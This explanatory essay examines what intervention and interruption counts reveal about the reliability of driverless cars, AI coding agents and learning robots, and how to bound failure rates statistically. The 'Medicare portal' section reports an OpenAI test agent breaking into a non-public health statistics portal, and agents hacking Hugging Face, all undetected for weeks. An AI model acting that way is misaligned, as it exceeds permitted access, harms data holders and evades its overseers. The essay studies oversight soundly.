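Driverless cars can still get help from people in a control centre. The new rules define two roles for this. A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time, and needs a permit from the DMV. A *remote assistant* gives the car information or a new goal, or instructs it to stop safely, while the car's system continues to drive. The DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too, but dropped the plan after companies objected that assistants do not perform the driving task.

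A remote assistant's advice usually doesn't count as a disengagement under the old rule, because the automated system stays on. The deleted draft would have counted more remote assistance, including cases in which an assistant intervened to stop the car safely without a request from the system.

Under the adopted rules, remote help appears mainly in the reports on immobilised vehicles. If a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to drive it away, the company must report how long it stood there and whether remote assistance had tried to move it. If an assistant gets the car going again with advice alone, the company probably never reports the event to the DMV.

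Suppose a fleet without test drivers drives a million miles, asks for advice 1,000 times and always manages to continue. It has no disengagements and perhaps no immobilisations, but people still helped it once every 1,000 miles. A car that stops and asks when it is unsure may be safer than one that guesses, so these requests don't necessarily mean the cars are dangerous. But they affect the cost of running the fleet and what happens when the connection fails or many cars ask at once. Companies don't have to count them in any of the reports on the DMV's new list.

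## What do interruption counts show about AI coding agents?

An AI coding agent is a program built on a large language model. A developer describes a task in plain words, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Each of these actions is a *tool call*. The developer can approve each action in advance, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. The software can log every approval and interruption, so companies can count them over millions of sessions.

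The learning curves of robot arms come from policies that change during training. A coding agent's policy is its language model, which its maker doesn't usually retrain during a session. A user's correction joins the text that the model reads for the rest of the session but doesn't change the network. Over time, the user learns which tasks to hand over, how to describe them and when to step in. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the outset but refined their requests and managed the agent as it worked. If someone's interruption rate changes over a few weeks with the same model, it is often because the user has adapted.

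### Three trends in one study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude, the company's language model. Much of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study divides each session into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

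| Measure | Whose sessions | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session | Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | all users, by experience | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | all users, by experience | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% (more experienced users) |

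The staff figures resemble a robot's learning curve. Interventions per session fell by 39%, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. But Claude itself sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and judged whether each task had succeeded. The success rate covers only the top level, while Anthropic doesn't limit the intervention average to that level, so the two trends may describe different work. If staff had started to use Claude Code for more small jobs, the average could have fallen even if hard tasks still needed as many interventions as before.

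Other things besides the model also changed between August and December. Anthropic found that the longest turns across all users (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes to suggest that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

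### Why experienced users interrupt more

The other two trends seem to contradict each other, because experienced users give the agent more freedom but also stop it more often. The following example is an illustration of how both can be true. Two people each supervise 100 turns of 10 actions, and the agent goes wrong in 12 of these turns:

| Per 100 turns | Approves every action | Lets the agent run |
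|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mistakes stopped by refusing approval | 6 | 0 |
| Mistakes stopped by interrupting | 5 | 9 |
| Mistakes missed | 1 | 3 |
| Interruption rate | 5% | 9% |

The second person trusts the agent more but interrupts it almost twice as often, because they have no earlier chance to stop a mistake. In this example they also miss more mistakes. With other numbers they might miss fewer, since someone who doesn't have to click through a thousand requests may pay more attention to the few that matter. The interruption rate could be 9% in either case.

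Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent, and adds that they may also have a better sense of when to intervene. Another possible explanation is that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which require more human input. A third is that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users must approve every action until they find the setting that turns this off, and some of the change may only reflect when they find it.

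Turn length could also matter. If users interrupt at a constant rate per minute, a longer turn is more likely to contain an interruption. Turns about 1.8 times as long would raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%, with no change in how people supervise. Measuring interruptions per minute of agent work would distinguish the effect of longer turns from a change in supervision.

The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The study's curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the curves on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These people may have interrupted often and approved freely even in their first week. If so, the curves partly compare heavy users with occasional ones. Following the same accounts over time would show how much each person changes.

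### What an approval is worth

An approval shows that the user allowed an action, but not that they examined it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey, run in late summer 2026, covered seven types of action, such as deleting files, reading passwords and connecting to outside services. In it, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type without looking closely. The share was 36% for access to the internet and other connected tools, and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files.

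Developers who carefully reviewed the finished code were hardly more careful about approvals. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters because an action can do harm that doesn't show up in the code. If the agent reads a password file and sends the contents elsewhere, the developer may inspect every changed line and find nothing wrong.

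The developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to scrutinise requests less, and they did not make up for it with more safeguards. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did in case heavy users simply hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

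These results make Anthropic's favoured explanation less certain. Some users who turn on auto-approval probably switch to watching the agent, and 57% of the developers in the survey said they watched its output and intervened when needed. Others may be checking less. The survey is self-reported and its sample was not meant to be representative, so we can't use it to estimate how large either group is.

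Even an attentive user can't judge every request. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) points out that developers must understand the project well to tell whether an agent's action calls for intervention. Someone who lets the agent write most of the code may gradually lose that understanding, and then approve more requests because they have less basis for objecting.

Changes to the software can also make approval counts from different months hard to compare. By default, Claude Code asks before it writes a file or runs a shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which a classifier checks each action for dangers such as mass deletion of files, so the user gets fewer requests. A user who switches to this mode will approve far fewer actions, even though neither the model nor the user's trust in it has changed.

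### Interruptions that aren't about danger

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. So at least 19% of interruptions had little to do with a mistake by the agent.

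In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Interruptions could therefore decline because agents understand requests better, even if they issue dangerous commands as often as before.

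Average interruption rates also depend on who is using the agent. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work only about 2%. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and that many new users could change the average interruption rate even if existing users interrupted as often as before.

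### When the agent stops to ask

Coding agents can also stop to ask for help, as robot-gated systems do. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%) and to ask for missing passwords or access (12%).

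Anthropic concludes that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode may also affect how often it asks. An agent that asks more questions can have a lower interruption rate without being more capable, because a user who answers a question in time doesn't need to interrupt.

An independent dataset gives a different picture. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that publishes their sessions. To compare their results with Anthropic's, they looked at the Claude Code sessions separately:

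| Event | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for clarification | about 3% |
| The user interrupts the agent | 4.5% |
| The user objects after the agent has finished | about 46% |

In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked them questions, the reverse of what Anthropic reports. The researchers were surprised by how seldom it asked. Their developers are early adopters working on public projects, while Anthropic's data covers all interactive use. The two teams may also have distinguished questions from ordinary ends of turns differently. It is hard to say how often Claude Code asks questions until both teams apply the same definition to the same sessions.

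The last row matters more for interpreting interruption counts. It covers corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work, as classified by a language model. Users objected in these ways about ten times as often as they interrupted. An interruption count misses a user who waits for the agent to finish and then tells it to start again, although this is an intervention in the ordinary sense. Waiting does little harm in a typical turn of less than a minute, but it may do a lot in a turn that lasts 45 minutes or includes a command the user can't undo.

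Neither count is a good measure of code quality. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, often called vibe coding, with sessions in which the human and agent both wrote some. Users objected at similar rates in both groups, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first and 0.15 in the second. Users can easily overlook a security flaw in a program that otherwise works.

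The dataset also shows that a language model's ratings of success partly measure interruptions. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings. In many of them, the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent could produce anything useful. Fewer interruptions will therefore tend to bring higher ratings. The same could be true of Anthropic's staff figures, where Claude judged success from the sessions.

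### Less human involvement in harder work

Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Claude reviewed each call and judged that a person was involved in 87% of those for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of those for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

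Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. It also suggests that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom, but it can't test this because it doesn't know how experienced these users are.

It also warns that both percentages are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's answers, Claude was almost always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. A conversation can contain text written by a human even when no human is steering it, for instance when an agent moderates users' messages. If Claude wrongly detected a person in half of the calls that had none, the true shares would be 74% for simple tasks and 34% for complex ones, and the gap between them would be 40 percentage points instead of 20. The percentages could also be too low, because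 a customer may have people check the results later, outside the conversation that Anthropic can see.

Being involved in a tool call is also a much weaker condition than intervening in it. A person who made the original request and is still reading along may count as involved, even if they would never have stopped the call.

### Help with half-day tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its internal figures show that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

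The figure counts one sentence of advice the same as an afternoon of corrections, so it doesn't mean that people did half of the work. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 3.3 interventions per session, because it is the share of tasks with at least one intervention and Anthropic's figure is an average. If interventions fell on tasks at random, an average of only 0.7 per task would be enough for half of them to have at least one. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI's published analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well be the hardest to supervise.

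Still, the result shows that high success rates on longer tasks can depend on human help. OpenAI's researchers are giving that help while running a growing number of agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Researchers who spent all day watching one agent at a time could have seen about 19 minutes of each hour of agent work. In practice they must have seen much less, so few interventions in these sessions would be weak evidence that nothing needed correcting.

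### The Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's own agents has shown how long a missed intervention can stay hidden. In June 2026 the company was evaluating an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

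| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The public learned of the breach on 24 September from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). He said nobody was believed to have lost personal information, and OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

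Nothing in this timeline suggests that anyone tried to stop the agent on 19 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI found the breach only when it searched the records of old runs, after learning that its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. For almost two months, the count of human interventions for this run would have been zero, the same as for a run in which the agent had read a few public tables and stopped. An intervention rate depends partly on whether people detect problems, and nobody noticed this one in time.

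The case comes from a company's internal testing, where billions of runs may take place with no user present. It therefore provides little evidence of how often a developer watching an agent would miss something similar. But long, unattended sessions are becoming more common outside the labs too, and there too agents do things that people don't see.

OpenAI has since begun to search for further cases. The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the company is working backwards through 50 petabytes of records, month by month, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified over 100 organisations, but not all of them had a breach, because OpenAI also sends notices when it isn't clear that the information was private. The search can uncover missed interventions only because OpenAI kept the records. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 20% of developers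 said they logged or audited what their agents did.

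## How much operation without intervention is evidence of safety?

If a robot works for a long time without failing, it probably doesn't fail very often. We can use the length of that run to calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. The simplest calculation assumes that the policy works alone and never changes, and that somebody notices every failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose every episode has the same probability $p$ of failing, whatever happened in the others. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would give such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper limit:

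$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Robotics tests often consist of 20 attempts. The four-legged robot of Peng and colleagues followed a person in all 20 trials of each situation, but a robot that fails one time in eight would also do this about 7% of the time. AutoSERL's 50 successes in 50 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8% on each task. For 20 trials without a failure, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a limit of 16.8%, slightly higher than a one-sided interval would give, because it uses a two-sided interval with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

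Surgeons have the same problem. When some were reporting keyhole operations without a single complication, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use $3/n$ for series of more than 30 patients. The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but people have wrongly used it to limit the number of future failures, as Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. A robot with a true failure rate of 1%, for instance, has about a 35% chance of failing more than 3 times in the next 300 episodes.

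A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so a robot that fails once needs about 475 episodes to support the same claim as 300 episodes without a failure.

Episodes on a real robot are often not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates factory work in which each job starts from the state the last one left behind, so it recommends treating whole runs as the unit of analysis or allowing for the dependence between jobs. Suppose the 300 clean episodes came from 10 sessions, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on how someone set up the camera for that session. The effective $n$ is then 10, and the limit is 26%.

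Readers need the number of runs to calculate any of this. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports that robot learning papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about how many runs it came from.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

The same formula shows why it is impractical to establish the death rate of self-driving cars through road tests. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

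Less severe events need much less driving, because human drivers have them more often:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These distances assume a perfect record, which Kalra and Paddock consider unrealistic. If the cars' fatality rate were as low as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would need 400 years to cover that distance. Safer cars would have to drive even farther for an equally precise estimate, because deaths would be rarer.

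### Failures that nobody notices

With a supervisor present, a clean record means that nobody intervened and nobody noticed a failure. Let $d$ be the share of failures that somebody notices. Noticed failures then occur at a rate of $pd$, and the rule of three applies to that rate:

$$pd \lesssim \frac{3}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \lesssim \frac{3}{nd}$$

If people notice half of all failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28% after 20 episodes without an intervention, and as high as 2% after 300. The team needs 600 such episodes to lower that limit to 1%.

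If the supervisor never notices one kind of failure, such as scratches inside the hole, $d$ is zero for that kind, and no number of episodes without intervention puts an upper bound on its rate.

### When the policy or its surroundings change

Most robots in this field keep learning while people count interventions. If the 300 clean episodes include nine equally spaced updates, the current version has completed only 30 of them, and those 30 alone give an upper limit of 9.5%. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, take the strict view that any change to a car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from its earlier miles.

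New conditions raise the same problem. If 5% of the 300 episodes took place in dim light, the limit for dim light is based on only 15 episodes and is 18%. A team that moves the robot to a dim workshop has much less evidence of safety than 300 episodes in dim light would provide.

When a system changes gradually, a *recurrent-event model* can estimate how the rate moves over time. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fitted such models to California disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. For car $i$, the expected number of disengagements up to day $t$ is

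$$\int_0^t \lambda_0(s)\,x_i(s)\,ds$$

where $x_i(s)$ is the distance the car drives on day $s$, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(s)$ is the number of disengagements per thousand miles. Hong and colleagues estimated $\lambda_0$ in two ways, with standard curves from software engineering and with a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. The best standard curves gave these results:

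| Company | Disengagements | Rate at the start, per 1,000 miles | Rate after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | about 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| Cruise | 154 | about 0.2 | about 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

A plain average over the two years would hide the improvement at the first three companies. The model also accounts for changes in mileage. Hong and colleagues used it to test whether some cars within a fleet had higher rates than others, and found no sign of this.

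Pony AI's starting value is very uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. More fundamentally, Hong and colleagues treat disengagements as a stand-in for reliability. Their data did not include speed or type of road, so they can't use the model to distinguish a better car from an easier route or a change in what the company reports.

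### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use what the engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally starts from a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, called the *prior*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues object that engineers can rarely justify a complete prior. With no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on details of the prior chosen for convenience.

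Their alternative, *conservative Bayesian inference*, needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal $\epsilon$. It then searches all the priors that agree with this statement for the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim. After $n$ miles without a failure, that confidence is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

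where $\theta$ is the confidence in the goal before the test and $p$ is the failure rate the engineers want to rule out. In the worst case, the system either just meets its goal or is just bad enough to break the claim, because a clean run then does least to separate the two.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to fatal crashes, with a goal 100 times better than the human rate. The last column below uses the same formula for a robot with a goal of 0.1% failures and a claim of 1%:

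| Confidence in the goal before the test | Miles without a death, to match human drivers | Clean robot episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 83 |
| 50% | 273 million | 326 |
| 10% | 476 million | 569 |
| Not used (rule of three) | 275 million | 299 |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the test to about a quarter of its length, while weak earlier evidence makes it longer, so it matters what justifies the 90% confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues have in mind a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify separately from the neural networks. Jackson and colleagues propose such a design, in which the main software must supply sensor evidence that its next action is safe, and a small monitor checks that evidence. A team that is 90% confident only because its supervisor has been intervening less has no such justification.

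The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal $\epsilon$, no matter how many miles are driven. After a single death, a company with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion if it had started with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

Conservative Bayesian inference also offers a middle way between discarding old evidence after a change and counting all of it. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. The distance the new version must drive depends on how sure the engineers are that it is no worse:

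| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Starting from 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version started with 90% confidence in a demanding goal, while the new one is supported only by a weaker, indirect argument. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

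*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a milder change, in which a car that has driven in winter continues into summer. The example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because 9% of summer situations are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure are worth about 120 in summer. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that evidence can lose most of its value even when conditions become easier.

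*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information instead of building caution into the estimate, because a deliberately pessimistic estimate can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a manager who uses a pessimistic failure rate for an old robot may replace it too readily with a new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues partly agree, and show that a prior chosen to be pessimistic for one purpose can be optimistic for another. They conclude that the worst case has to be worked out separately for each kind of claim.

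### Extending the curve to severe failures

Minor interventions are common enough to give a smooth curve, so it is tempting to extend the curve to failures too rare to count. This assumes that both decline together. In the following illustration, minor takeovers halve every month because the policy learns from them. The policy also fails severely in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 episodes, which is too rare for it to learn from:

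| Per 1,000 episodes | At the start | After 5 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor takeovers | 100 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Severe failures if both decline together | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Actual severe failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After ten months, the extended curve understates the rate of severe failures by a factor of 1,000. Even a perfect fit to the minor takeovers would not reveal this error, because those takeovers contain no information about the rare situation. The team would need about 30,000 clean episodes to confirm that the severe failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, however fast the curve falls.

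Extrapolation is also risky for common events. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, a standard curve of the wrong shape stayed inaccurate even when they greatly increased the number of cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues would use an extrapolated trend only as the prior for a conservative Bayesian calculation. Someone would first have to remove false alarms from the record, add missed interventions, and confirm that about 99% of the model's past "99% confidence" forecasts came true.

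### Finding out what people missed

To correct the rule of three for failures the supervisor misses, a team can estimate $d$ by planting faults and counting how many the supervisor catches. It could insert recorded failures into the video that a remote supervisor watches, or briefly run a deliberately bad policy in simulation. If the supervisor catches 16 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of $d$ is 80%, but the 95% lower limit is only 60%. After 300 clean episodes, the corresponding upper limits on the failure rate are 1.25% and 1.7%. The second figure combines two limits that can each be wrong 5% of the time, so it holds with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.

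Published detection rates from planted faults vary widely, as recent tests of AI systems that review scientific papers show:

- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30.
- In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones.
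- In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an automated checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, ranging from 54% of wrong cross-references to 67% of mathematical errors.

These figures don't measure how well people supervise robots, but they show that $d$ depends on who is checking and on the kind of fault. Planted faults therefore have to resemble real ones. They should also be rare, since a supervisor who sees 20 failures in an hour will probably watch more closely than usual.

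Another way to check for missed problems is to review a random sample of the periods in which nobody intervened. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software faults in AI systems, did this with reports that an automated filter had rejected. Two people independently checked 600 of these reports without seeing the filter's reasons and found 4 genuine faults. Scaled up to all the rejected reports, this suggests that the filter missed about 45 genuine faults (95% interval 14 to 111). It kept 264, so it found about 85% of the total (70% to 95%).

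A robotics team could review recordings in the same way, but the rule of three applies to the review too. If 300 randomly chosen episodes out of 10,000 contain no missed failures, the full set could still contain about 100. The reviewers also can't find damage that the cameras didn't record.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses such a review for a monitor that can override a car's plan. If the monitor let the plan go ahead, reviewers can usually see afterwards whether that was a mistake. If it intervened, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as in Waymo's replays. In one example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two missed interventions and two needless ones. A coarser log would show four errors without distinguishing the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad warn that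 even cautious-looking assumptions about the missing detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

With two reviewers, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose they independently check the same recordings. The first finds 40 problems and the second 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all problems, then the 30 they found are 60% of the total:

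$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together they found $40 + 30 - 24 = 46$ different problems, so about 4 remain. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 5 in either direction.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same problems. If the recordings also contain 20 scratches that neither person can see, the true total is 70, but the calculation still gives 50. Litvak's experiment, in which the true total was known, shows this in practice. All the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the 7 they all missed were cases in which he had deleted information. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper, uses the two-reviewer model to argue that two or three structured reviews catch nearly all defects. That is plausible only if the reviews tend to miss different defects.

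### A staged test for less supervision

A team that wants to supervise a robot less can combine these methods in five stages. Suppose the robot is the arm with the peg, each episode takes a minute, and resetting the scene takes another half minute.

1. **Freeze the policy.** The team stops all updates and keeps the control settings fixed, since a different control rate also changes the system under test. This makes a constant failure rate a reasonable assumption, but doesn't show that the rate is low. While the test runs, the policy can't learn from its mistakes.

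2. **Measure unaided failures by severity.** The supervisor may use only an emergency stop, and every stop counts as a failure. A clean run of 300 episodes takes 7.5 hours and limits the failure rate to 1%. That limit is the same for a slow insertion and a broken gripper, although the team will want a much lower one for the gripper. If some episodes fail, the measured rate is still rough. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty of a success rate near 90% at 19 percentage points either way after 10 episodes, and 6 points after 100.

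3. **Estimate detection.** The team plants faults and has two people review a sample of the recordings from ordinary supervised work. This gives a value of $d$ for correcting the earlier supervised record, and shows which failures the supervisor tends to miss. It can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant and no reviewer can see. If two people each watch 300 one-minute recordings, the review takes 10 hours of work.

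4. **Widen the conditions one at a time.** The team repeats the unaided test with new pegs, dimmer light or a different table. Each test covers only its own condition, so four conditions need four times as many episodes, unless there is a good argument that a new one is no harder. Combinations such as a new peg in dim light need further tests.

5. **Reduce supervision gradually and keep sampling.** Salako and Muhammad describe an approach called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which each period of safe operation justifies a longer one. If the failure rate is at most 1%, the next 10 episodes have at least a 90% chance of passing without failure. At 0.1%, the same is true of the next 100. The team continues to review random episodes afterwards, because the gripper wears out and conditions change. If the arm does 1,000 episodes a week and reviewers check 50, a rise in the failure rate from 1%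 to 5% would increase the failures in the sample from one every two weeks to five. The sample would probably reveal this within a few weeks, but it can't prevent the failures in the meantime.

Several methods can reduce the testing needed. *Physical AI* describes a test for comparing two policies that stops once the evidence is sufficient and needs up to 32% fewer trials than equally accurate alternatives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to measures that give partial credit. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) supplements a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), combining real and simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if the simulator predicts real results well, but saves none if it predicts them badly.

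Such savings matter little for rare failures. For evidence that the arm's failure rate is at most 0.1%, the team needs 3,000 clean episodes, or 75 hours of testing, in each condition. For a rate of one in a million, the team needs 3 million episodes, or more than eight years of testing day and night. When a failure is severe enough to require that lower rate, the team has to rely mainly on other safeguards, such as a physical limit on the arm's force.
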